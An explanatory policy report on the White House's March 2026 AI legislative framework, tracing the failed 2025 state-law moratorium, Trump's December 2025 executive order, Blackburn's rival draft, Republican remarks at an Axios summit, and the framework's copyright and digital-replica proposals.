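# Republican divisions over the White House AI legislative framework of 2026

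## What is the White House AI framework, and where did it come from?

The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence is a four-page list of recommendations that the White House published on 20 March 2026. In it, President Donald Trump's administration asks Congress to pass one national law on artificial intelligence (AI) that would override many state AI laws. The recommendations are divided into seven parts and cover subjects including child safety, electricity bills, copyright and free speech. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress at the time, but they disagreed among themselves about several parts of the framework and about how much power to take from the states.

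The framework is nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "legislative wish list, not proposed statutory text". For its proposals to become law, a member of Congress has to put them in a bill, both chambers have to pass it, and the president has to sign it. On the day of release, the administration said it looked forward to doing this with Congress "in the coming months". Six months later, House Speaker Mike Johnson was promising "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

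### What preemption means

Preemption is the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. For example, federal law lets a state stay on standard time all year, as Hawaii and most of Arizona do, but not on daylight saving time. Rowe (2026), in *Daylight saving time debate returns as winter draws near*, counted at least 19 states that had approved year-round daylight saving time. Their residents still change their clocks twice a year because the state measures can take effect only if the federal rule changes. The House voted for such a change in July 2026, but the Senate had not acted as of late October, according to News From The States' *Time for change?* (2026).

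Federal preemption comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that specifies which state laws it overrides, or by implication, when judges find that federal rules fill a whole field or that a state law conflicts with them. A statute can also include a savings clause, which protects listed kinds of state law from preemption. Much of the Republican dispute over AI is about which state laws to preempt expressly and which to protect with a savings clause.

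Federal statutes already preempt some state laws on banking, air travel, medicines and car safety. Congress usually replaces state rules with federal ones, but it has sometimes left a gap. When it deregulated air fares in 1978, it also barred the states from regulating them. The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws looked more like the airline case, which was a large part of the problem with it.

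### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. His committee approved the bill 30–24 on party lines. According to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), Guthrie was responding to the patchwork of state rules. State legislators had passed more than 130 AI laws in 2024, while Congress had passed four of the more than 220 AI bills before it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House task force on AI, argued that a patchwork was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI". Opponents argued from the same record that the states had to act if Congress would not.

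The moratorium would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed laws at risk in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025). They included Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the right to opt out of automated profiling in states such as Texas and Virginia, and possibly Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a performer's voice from imitation. Cantwell opposed the measure and had reason to make the list long, but many of the laws on it came from Republican states, which helps explain what followed.

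The full House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May. By then its drafters had exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of the Senate pass a budget bill, but the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. To receive additional money from the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a state would have to refrain from enforcing its AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, but many state officials opposed it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and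 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the Republican opponents. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the ban from ten years to five and exempted child safety laws and measures like the ELVIS Act. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported critics' objection that the exemptions would not protect state rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn backed out that Monday night, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025 (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no.

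The 99–1 vote overstates how much the Senate opposed preemption. Cruz voted to strip out the provision only after his deal had collapsed, and he said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the measure, conceded that it had looked likely to survive just hours earlier. The vote does show that Republican senators would not save a moratorium that Republican governors and one determined colleague were fighting, and that offered no federal protections to replace the state ones. Guthrie promised to keep trying.

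### Trump's order of December 2025

A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defense bill, failed later in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026). Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

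A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump had to use powers that federal agencies already had. He gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers may argue, for instance, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal rules already preempt it. The Commerce Department got 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list were to lose access to part of the remaining BEAD money, as far as federal law allowed, a penalty much like the one the Senate had rejected in July. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways that federal rules on disclosure and deception might override state AI laws.

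All of this was meant to be temporary, until Congress passed a national standard. Trump told the investor David Sacks, then his special adviser for AI and crypto, and Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, to write a recommendation for that legislation together. Both had supported the 2025 pause on state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). This time, Trump barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on most matters of data center infrastructure, or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. He gave no reason for these exceptions in the order, but child safety had been one of Blackburn's main objections in the summer, and he probably listed it first deliberately.

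He also said that besides overriding state rules, a national law should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. These last four aims became the first four parts of the framework.

### The seven parts

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) contains 27 main recommendations. The White House's accompanying announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), lists "six key objectives" and treats preemption separately, as the condition on which those six depend.

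| Part | What the White House asks Congress to do |
|---|---|
| I. Children and parents | Give parents better controls, and require AI services that minors are likely to use to adopt age checks and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm |
| II. Communities | Keep new data centers from raising household electricity bills, speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure, and strengthen the fight against AI-enabled scams |
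| III. Intellectual property | Leave the dispute over training AI on copyrighted works to the courts, and consider protecting people against AI imitations of their voice or likeness |
| IV. Free speech | Stop the federal government from pressing AI companies to change content for political reasons, and give Americans a remedy when agencies try |
| V. Innovation | Let companies test AI under relaxed rules, open federal datasets for AI training, and create no new AI regulator |
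| VI. Workforce | Add AI training to existing education and job programs, and study how AI changes the tasks that make up a job |
| VII. Preemption | Override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but spare laws that bind everyone and do not single out AI, zoning laws, and rules on a state's own use of AI |

The National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes the framework as favoring a larger federal role while leaving the states some authority. That description is fair, although "some" could mean a little or a lot. The phrase "undue burdens" in the framework's last part closely resembles the wording that critics had attacked in the Cruz compromise, and the White House does not define it.

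Most of the list is just as general. Cooper and colleagues note, for example, that the White House wants Congress to require AI services to have features that protect minors but does not name those features. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* adds that the framework is not tied to any specific bill. This vagueness is politically useful because Republicans who disagree with one another can all welcome the same four pages. House Republican leaders and key committee chairs did so on the day the framework appeared. Their disagreements were bound to return once someone had to draft the legislation.

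### Free speech and the missing regulator

Conservatives have long alleged that technology companies are biased against their views, which the companies deny. Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026) describes the framework's free speech section, Part IV, as a response to that complaint. But the section's proposals would restrict only the government, so a company that chose to tilt its chatbot to the left or right would not violate them. The White House asks Congress to forbid federal officials to coerce AI providers or other technology companies into banning, adding or altering content "based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also asks Congress to give Americans an effective means of redress when a federal agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information the platform provides.

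Of the two requests, the one about redress would probably change more. The First Amendment already forbids much official censorship, but that protection is of little use to someone who has no practical way to enforce it. The White House does not specify whether redress would mean a lawsuit, money or a complaint to the agency concerned, or whether it would be open to the person whose words were removed, the company that was pressured, or both. Cooper and colleagues also point out that the framework supplies no objective baseline for ideological neutrality. If an official asks a company to correct a chatbot's answer about vaccines or an election, whether that is coercion with a partisan agenda or the correction of an error will depend on who is judging, and a court would need some test for telling them apart.

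In Part V of the framework, the White House asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", meaning an agency that could write binding regulations for AI as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Existing agencies would oversee AI in the fields they know, so the Food and Drug Administration would handle diagnostic software and banking regulators would handle lending models. Industry would lead in writing technical standards. One sensible argument for relying on existing agencies is that they already have staff, legal powers and knowledge of their industries, which a new body would spend years acquiring.

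The plan works less well for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because they do not belong to any particular industry. Under Part VII, states could not regulate the development of these models either. If Congress granted both requests, developers would answer to whatever standard Congress wrote into the law and to agencies whose powers were designed for other purposes. The White House wants that standard to be "minimally burdensome" but does not specify what it should contain. In Part II, it asks that national security agencies gain enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and that they consult the developers. This would not give the agencies authority to set conditions on the models.

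This also makes the case for preemption somewhat lopsided. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of broad preemption usually claim two benefits: uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. The White House relies heavily on uniformity, while for expertise it offers only existing agencies.

Part V also calls for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules. Cruz had already introduced a sandbox bill that would give AI developers two-year waivers from regulations, renewable up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

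### Blackburn's draft

On 18 March 2026, two days before the framework appeared, Blackburn released her own discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. A discussion draft is the text of a possible bill that a legislator publishes for comment before formally introducing it. Blackburn's is 291 pages long (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) describes a draft organized around "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. These closely match the four aims in Trump's order, which lists copyrights instead of creators and censorship instead of conservatives. For children, the draft would impose a duty of care on AI developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also end Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields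 online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Creators would gain rights against AI training and AI imitation. Communities would get quarterly reports on AI-related layoffs and some protection from higher electricity rates.

Blackburn's provisions for conservatives differ from the framework's free speech section mainly because they apply directly to companies. Outside auditors would check AI systems for discrimination by political affiliation. Blackburn would also write into law Trump's order against "woke AI", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. This is somewhat at odds with the White House's request that officials stop pressing companies to alter content, since a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust its model to the officials' idea of neutrality. Defenders can argue that a government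 may choose what it buys, but Congress would still have to decide when a condition of purchase becomes coercion.

Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* traces much of the draft to earlier bills by Blackburn and by colleagues in both parties. Several are by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, including a ban on AI companion chatbots for children and a Department of Energy program to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Committees had generally not taken up these bills for amendment and a vote in that Congress. Combining them gave Blackburn a broad coalition of authors, but it also meant that several committees could claim jurisdiction over the bill and any of them could hold it up.

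Blackburn said at a hearing that day that the president had asked her "to take a shot at drafting this" as a starting point. Asked about the draft, a White House spokesperson did not directly address it. When the framework came out, it overlapped with her priorities, but Alston & Bird (2026) found notable differences on copyright, AI developer liability and Section 230. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* notes that her draft would also displace fewer state laws. Blackburn declined to endorse the White House's version. By late March there were two Republican plans, both stemming from the same executive order. The longer one was Blackburn's, and she had done more than any other senator to defeat the moratorium.

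### The main Republicans and their posts

Trump had told two advisers, Kratsios and Sacks, to write the recommendations. A week after the recommendations came out, only Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), was still in the same job. Sacks announced on 26 March that he was stepping down as AI and crypto czar, the informal name for his post. Nandita Bose of Reuters reported that he had used up his time as a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of work in a 12-month period. He became co-chair of the president's council of outside advisers on science and technology, and said he would keep promoting the framework in that role.

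Cruz had the strongest institutional position in the Senate because he chaired the Commerce Committee. Blackburn's office sent him her draft before its release, but Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* reported that his position on it was unclear. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee and would leave the Senate if she won. Hawley chaired a Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, a smaller post than Cruz's, and his influence came mostly from the bills he wrote.

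Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in 2025, was working on an AI bill in the House by March 2026. Kat Cammack of Florida sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Guthrie had introduced the moratorium in May 2025.

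## What was said at the Axios summit in March 2026?

The news organization Axios held its fourth annual AI+DC Summit on 25 March 2026, five days after the White House published the framework. The summit was an afternoon of stage interviews at the National Building Museum in Washington. Kratsios spoke for the White House, and three members of Congress appeared: Hawley, Cammack and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. Most of the other speakers were executives, including Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, and the heads of the power company Constellation and the coding company Replit.

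The summit is known mainly for a story Axios published two days later, *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. The story reported that attendees had "grumbled about a lack of clarity" in the framework's copyright section, and that Republican members of Congress had shown "diverging opinions on AI's impact on voters and kids". It described divisions beneath the party's apparent consensus and listed child safety, copyright and data centers as the sticking points. Republicans did disagree about all three in 2026, but the remarks at the summit are rather weak evidence of a rift, and some are evidence against one.

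### The sponsors

Axios' *Takeaways from the 2026 summit* (2026) lists seven sponsors: Accenture Federal Services, Adobe, Allison, Anthropic, Build American AI, Skydio and UnitedHealth Group. Several had a direct interest in AI law, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Adobe, which sells the AI image generator Firefly and markets it as safe from copyright trouble.

Build American AI is an advocacy group and, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports the AI industry. It planned advertisements promoting federal regulation of AI instead of state regulation, so at least one sponsor of the summit was campaigning for much the same thing that Kratsios had come to promote.

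Four of the sponsors also had their own interviews on stage, which Axios labeled as sponsors' content in its write-up. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in hers that over 70% of Americans want the government to play a role in the future of AI.

Despite the sponsors' funding, the program included critics such as Hawley, one of the industry's harshest opponents in either party. The evening before, at an Anthropic-sponsored reception, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, defended state AI laws. She argued that the Constitution reserves power to the states over matters such as public safety, and that this power covers deepfakes and election interference (Axios' *The U.S. Constitution should protect state-level AI regulation, Rep. Ross says* (2026)).

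### Kratsios on timing

Kratsios told Ashley Gold of Axios that the framework was in its "early innings". GovCIO Media's *White House Sets Sights on National AI Legislation by 2027* quotes him calling it "the start of a conversation with Congress". He expected it to be a big part of the year's agenda and urged legislators to draft a bill that could reach the president's desk. When Gold asked whether the goal was to get a bill there in 2026, he replied, "Yes, we want to try to get it as expeditiously as possible."

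He had been giving that answer all week. "This year. As fast as we can," he said the night before the framework came out, in an interview for Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. He was a little more cautious on 24 March at the Hill and Valley Forum, another Washington technology conference. Route Fifty's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step in national AI* (2026) reports that he called finding a bipartisan bill that could pass both chambers "a big challenge", but said he was optimistic.

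Axios was less hopeful, predicting on the day of the framework's release that passing anything like it would be "incredibly hard" even with Republicans in control of Congress. By mid-September, Axios considered federal consensus "almost unimaginable this year" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

"We believe that we can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it," Kratsios said, according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’ on state AI*. By "other stuff" he meant popular measures such as child safety rules and protection from higher power bills. States would also keep some freedom, for instance over how their agencies buy AI. This was a change from the 2025 moratorium, which Kratsios had supported and which offered no federal protections in return.

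He was vaguer about what those protections would be. Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* reports that when Gold pressed him about voters' fears over jobs and child safety, he kept returning to the technology companies' promise to supply their own electricity. That promise may have been the only settled commitment he could offer, since the framework left the details of child safety to Congress.

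### The Los Angeles verdict

On the day of the summit, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a trial over a plaintiff's addiction to social media. The verdict was an obvious topic for the interviewers to raise with both Republicans.

Asked whether the verdict against Meta should influence how an AI bill treats children's online safety, Cammack said it was not "the bombshell that everyone thinks that it is". She called it "more of a level-setter" as legislators tried to reconcile the House and Senate approaches to the subject. Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and wanted Congress to respond by prohibiting AI chatbots for minors. A New Mexico jury had also found against Meta that week, and Hawley said the juries had just declared that "no amount of profit justifies destroying a child's life".

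Hawley went further in his conversation with Gold, which Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) recounts. He said the first thing Congress needed to pass was a law to stop chatbots from targeting children, and if legislators could not agree on that, he did not know what they could agree on. He hoped a committee would soon take up his own chatbot bill, the GUARD Act.

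The two Republicans differed in tone and urgency, but Axios made the contrast look sharper by setting their answers side by side. They were replying to interviewers, not to each other. Cammack was asked what the verdict in a social media trial meant for an AI bill, and a legislator could worry a great deal about chatbots and still doubt that this case settled much. A "level-setter" is also normally something that gives everyone the same starting point, so calling the verdict one is modest praise rather than a dismissal.

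The Axios story describes a party split between those who would hold platforms liable for harm and those who prefer lighter rules on transparency and parental controls. Hawley clearly does not want the lighter rules, but Cammack's quotes in the story don't show which side she would take.

Other Republicans shared Hawley's reaction. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Youth Safety Verdicts Drive Calls for Hill Action* (2026) reported on the same day that top House and Senate Republicans thought the two trials made new mandates on technology companies more urgent. On this question, Hawley, the supposed rebel, was closer to his party's senior figures than Cammack was.

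### What they said about voters

Only Hawley's side of the claimed Republican disagreement about voters is on record. He said "we will be punished" if legislators let technology companies "run roughshod over voters" by setting no requirements for the companies on electricity bills and water use. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had just unveiled a bill to pause all new data center construction, and Hawley said it "gets at" those concerns. St. Joseph Post's *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium* (2026) also reports his prediction that, without guarantees on bills and water, residents would "start saying no to all of these data centers". He also told the audience that politicians who wanted to be pro-worker had to "start doing stuff for workers".

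Axios, Nextgov and GovCIO Media all quote Cammack's interview, but none of them quotes her talking about voters. The remarks they quote are about startups, state laws and the verdict, and don't show that she disagreed with Hawley about what voters wanted or thought data centers were politically safe. She may well have said something else that justified the comparison, since the Axios reporters were at the event.

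### What they agreed on

Nextgov reported much more agreement in the same interviews. Its article opens with an administration official joining Republican lawmakers in calling for an AI moratorium. The word "moratorium" is misleading, because Hawley's main point was that the framework differs from the moratorium he had voted to remove in 2025. He said the White House now wanted Congress to "put down a federal standard" instead of only blocking state laws.

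Hawley then said that if Congress protected children, stopped data centers from driving up electricity rates and let states keep enforcing their zoning laws, it would have "the makings" of "a national framework that could really work". He thought the White House's plan still needed to be developed further, but he was encouraged that it spared whole groups of state laws, especially those on child safety, which he said should remain in place "no matter what".

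This was a noticeable shift for Hawley. Two months earlier, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) had described him as breaking with many Republicans by opposing efforts to block state AI rules. In that interview he named electricity rates and children's safety as the two populist issues Republicans should rally around. In March the same two issues headed his list of conditions for a national law. The White House had put both in its framework, and he responded by treating preemption as negotiable.

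Cammack called the framework a "good-faith first attempt" to balance innovation with regulation, according to GovCIO Media. She said it was "just not realistic" to have no framework or guardrails, but she worried about pushing innovators out of the field and thought that avoiding this would "require some preemption". She said companies, particularly startups, could not comply with 50 different state frameworks "and really survive". She admitted that deciding how much to preempt would be difficult.

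Both Cammack and Hawley accepted a federal law that would override some state laws, but their reasons differed and could conflict. Cammack wanted preemption to spare companies from 50 sets of rules, while Hawley would tolerate it in exchange for federal protections, provided that state child safety laws survived. One bill could probably satisfy both if only a few states had such laws. But if dozens of states wrote their own rules for children's use of chatbots, startups would again have to follow dozens of sets of rules, and Congress would have to disappoint either Cammack or Hawley. Nobody at the summit seems to have asked either of them about this.

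### How strong is the evidence of a rift?

The copyright complaint is the weakest part of the Axios story. The reporters don't name the attendees who complained, or say how many there were or whom they worked for. An audience at an event like this could include lobbyists, executives and congressional staff of both parties. Their confusion would be a fair reason to criticize the framework's drafting, but it would not show that Republicans disagreed with one another.

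Axios also hosted an Adobe-sponsored roundtable on copyright that day and published the participants' names. In Axios' *Copyright protection in the AI era will be up to the courts* (2026), the participants describe the law on AI training as unsettled, but none is on record as calling the framework unclear. The closest comment came from Adobe's chief legal officer, Louise Pentland, who said the future of AI depended on giving creators "more clarity [and] more control". She was speaking as the sponsor and not specifically about the White House's text.

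The sample of legislators is also small and unusual. Hawley and Cammack were two of more than 250 Republicans in Congress. Axios describes Hawley as holding one of the toughest anti-AI positions in Congress and as a possible presidential candidate in 2028, so almost any other Republican on the program would have looked friendlier to the industry. Cammack chairs a technology task force for a conservative House caucus, according to the Republican Study Committee's *Emerging Technology Task Force*. She is probably the better guide to ordinary House Republicans, but one member cannot represent the whole conference.

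A day before the rift story, Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026) presented the summit as a clash between a confident industry and anxious politicians of both parties, including Hawley and Warner. Axios' own list of five takeaways also does not include a division among Republicans. These accounts are compatible with the rift story, but they suggest that a split in the party was not the most obvious thing a listener would have noticed.

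Other outlets' reporting from around this time was mixed. Semafor called Republican lawmakers "all in" on an AI bill, citing Speaker Johnson's statement at the Hill and Valley Forum that "inaction is unacceptable", although Johnson gave no timeline. Axios's account has more support on data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* reported opposition inside the party, and E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers* found congressional Republicans "far from settling on a strategy of their own".

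The word "widening" is harder to defend than "rift". Showing that a gap is growing requires an earlier point of comparison. The best one available is Hawley's own position in January, and he had since moved toward the White House. "Unresolved" would have been a more accurate description of the differences.

The disagreement over child safety mattered more than it appeared to at the summit. Administration officials and Republican lawmakers were considering attaching a new moratorium to existing child safety bills, according to Route Fifty, which credits The Washington Post. Tony Samp, who heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Nextgov/FCW for the same article that including the moratorium would make such a package harder to pass. Combining the two in one bill would have required Republicans to settle preemption and child safety together.

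## What does the copyright section say, and why was it found unclear?

Part III of the framework sets out the White House's position on copyright in a statement of purpose and four recommendations, totaling fewer than 300 words. The administration believes that training AI on copyrighted works is lawful, but it wants the courts to decide. It asks Congress to stay out of that dispute and to consider letting creators bargain with AI companies as a group. It also asks Congress to consider a federal law on digital replicas, which are AI-generated imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. Axios did not report exactly what attendees at its summit found unclear, so any explanation of their complaint has to be inferred from the framework's text.

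### How training copies a work

To build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a developer gathers an enormous amount of text by downloading web pages, scanning books or taking files from existing collections. Software splits the stored text into short pieces called tokens. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and after each error an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. The finished model consists of those numbers and does not contain a library of the original texts, although it can sometimes reproduce passages it has memorized.

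Copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it. A developer therefore needs permission or a legal excuse as soon as it stores the first article or book, whatever the chatbot later writes. The excuse that AI companies rely on is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act. *Fair Use in Current Artificial Intelligence Lawsuits*, from Ohio State University Libraries, discusses how the test applies to AI. In outline, the factors ask:

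- **Purpose.** Is the use commercial, and is it "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original?
- **Nature of the work.** A novel gets stronger protection than a list of facts.
- **Amount.** How much did the user copy? Training usually takes whole works, but a court may accept this if the purpose requires it.
- **Market effect.** Does the copying reduce what the owner can earn from the work, now or in markets the owner could reasonably enter?

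There is no formula for combining the answers, and much depends on the evidence each side presents. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not (EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*).

### Taking a side and deferring to the courts

Law professor Edward Lee's blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, described the White House as trying to "thread the needle" on fair use. In a single sentence, the administration gives its opinion that training does not violate copyright law, acknowledges arguments to the contrary, and supports letting the courts resolve the issue. Lee has argued in his scholarship that training is highly transformative, so he is a fairly sympathetic reader.

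The two halves of the sentence are consistent, since governments often hold a view on a legal question while accepting that judges will decide it. But a publisher or an AI company reading the sentence in March would have wanted to know whether the administration would stay neutral or argue for its view in court while the judges were deciding, and the text allowed either.

The request to Congress is harder to interpret. The White House wants legislators to avoid "any actions that would impact" the courts' decision on whether training is fair use. That clearly rules out a law declaring that training is or is not fair use. Read literally, it also rules out a law that only requires developers to disclose which works they trained on. Such a law would not change the legal test, but it would allow authors to sue who now cannot prove that a company copied their books, and judges would see evidence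 they otherwise would not. A narrower reading, that Congress should only leave the fair use doctrine alone, seems more sensible, but the White House did not write it that way.

In the last recommendation of Part III, the White House asks Congress to keep monitoring the courts and to evaluate whether creators need protections beyond those in the framework. It does not specify how long Congress should wait, or whether Congress should add protections or accept the outcome if the AI companies win a final court ruling.

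### Outputs and inputs

The statement of purpose at the top of Part III says that creators should be protected from "AI-generated outputs that infringe their protected content", but it does not call for any protection covering inputs, the works that developers copy for training.

The difference could matter a lot to a novelist. If a chatbot prints a chapter of her book on request, that output probably infringes her copyright. If it writes a new thriller in her style, the output probably doesn't, because copyright does not cover style. Her complaint then would be that the company copied her books to build the product, and the White House leaves that issue to the courts. Infringing outputs are already illegal, and none of the four recommendations would give her a new remedy against them, so the opening promise mostly restates rights she already has.

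Kratsios's remarks at the summit did not make this clearer. He told Axios that the administration wanted to make sure that books, music and films "are not essentially used as outputs of an AI model for commercial purposes". Axios paraphrased the framework's aim as ensuring that artists are protected and compensated, instead of letting technology companies use their work for free. His quoted words fit the framework's text because they concern outputs, but the paraphrase goes well beyond it. If the courts rule that training is fair use, nothing in Part III would stop companies from training on lawfully acquired books without paying. Someone who heard that artists would be compensated and then read the four pages could reasonably have been confused.

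### Bargaining as a group

The closest thing to compensation in the framework is the request that Congress "consider" enabling licensing frameworks or collective rights systems. These would let rights holders negotiate together for payment from AI companies without breaking antitrust law.

Suppose that 20 rival newspaper publishers each want $5 million for the right to train on their archives. If they negotiate separately, an AI company can sign up the five cheapest and tell the other 15 that it has enough news. The publishers would have much more bargaining power if they all agreed not to sell for less than $5 million. But competitors who agree on a minimum price are fixing prices, which the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids, and the AI company could sue them for three times its losses. An antitrust exemption would let the publishers make their agreement legally.

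Some collective licensing is already legal. ASCAP, an organization of songwriters and music publishers, sells a single license covering millions of songs to radio stations and bars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that such blanket licenses are not automatically price fixing, partly because no songwriter could offer that product alone. But ASCAP has operated under a court decree since 1941, and its members remain free to make their own deals. For AI licensing, an antitrust exemption would mainly offer copyright holders legal certainty and perhaps the power to refuse deals as a group. The White House does not say whether it wants them to have that power, which AI companies would presumably fight hardest. It also does not say whether the licensing groups would be voluntary or whether a freelance illustrator could join on the same terms as a large publisher.

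The White House adds that any such law "should not address when or whether such licensing is required". Congress could therefore let the publishers bargain together but could not make an AI company bargain with them. Whether the company has a reason to bargain depends on what it expects to happen in court.

Suppose the 20 publishers have a joint claim worth $100 million and the company's lawyers see a 30% chance of losing. The expected loss is $30 million. If fighting the case would cost another $5 million, the company should be willing to pay up to about $35 million for a deal. With a 70% chance of losing, the limit rises to $75 million. If the company is certain to win, the limit falls to the $5 million in legal costs, plus whatever the company would pay for things it cannot get by copying, such as a live news feed. These figures ignore attitudes to risk, and a company that could not survive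 a $100 million judgment would pay more.

Bargaining jointly would still help in this example. A single publisher with a $5 million claim and a 30% chance of winning can expect $1.5 million, which does not justify a lawsuit that costs $5 million. Twenty publishers can share that cost. But the exemption would only help them use the bargaining power they have, which depends mostly on the fair use question that Congress is supposed to leave alone.

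The drafters may not have noticed that making licensing easier could also influence how judges decide fair use, because the fourth factor concerns lost income. In 1994 the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The judges counted the publishers' lost license fees as market harm, partly because a clearinghouse had made licenses easy to buy. If Congress helped create a similar clearinghouse for AI training, publishers would cite it in court. A law passed under the second recommendation of Part III could therefore count as one of the "actions that would impact" the courts under the first.

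How much difference this would make is uncertain. Thomson Reuters argued in a case against the legal research company ROSS Intelligence that unlicensed copying had harmed an emerging market for AI training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Two federal judges in California rejected a similar argument as circular in 2025, reasoning that a missed license fee counts as a loss only if the law required a license. But litigants clearly think the practicality of licensing is worth arguing about. In the main OpenAI case, the Creative Artists Agency filed a brief contending that training licenses are workable. The agency said it advocated no outcome, but *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) points out that this argument favors the plaintiffs.

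### Digital replicas

Copyright protects a recording of a song, but not the singer's voice. Someone who uses AI to make a new song that sounds like her may not have copied any recording closely enough to infringe. Singers and actors have instead relied on state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act explicitly covers voices, while other states give much weaker protection.

The White House asks Congress to consider a federal framework against the unauthorized distribution or commercial use of AI-generated replicas of a person's "voice, likeness, or other identifiable attributes". It wants clear exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting and other expressive works that the First Amendment protects, and safeguards against using the law to suppress speech.

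Republicans are closest to agreement on this part of Part III. Blackburn's discussion draft includes her NO FAKES Act, which she and three senators from both parties had reintroduced in April 2025. Under the act, people and companies would be liable for distributing an unauthorized replica of someone's voice or visual likeness. A platform would be liable for hosting one if it knew the replica was unauthorized, according to Blackburn's office. The bill exempts uses such as news, commentary and parody.

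The White House's version is broader in one respect, since "other identifiable attributes" could include a signature gesture or a catchphrase, but it is vaguer in several others. It does not address platforms, so it is unclear whether a video site would have to remove a fake or whether only the person who posted it would be responsible. The exception for "other expressive works" is also hard to apply. A film that uses AI to recreate a dead actor is an expressive work, but it is also what many actors want to prevent. Congress would have to decide whether the exception covers such films or leave the decision to judges.

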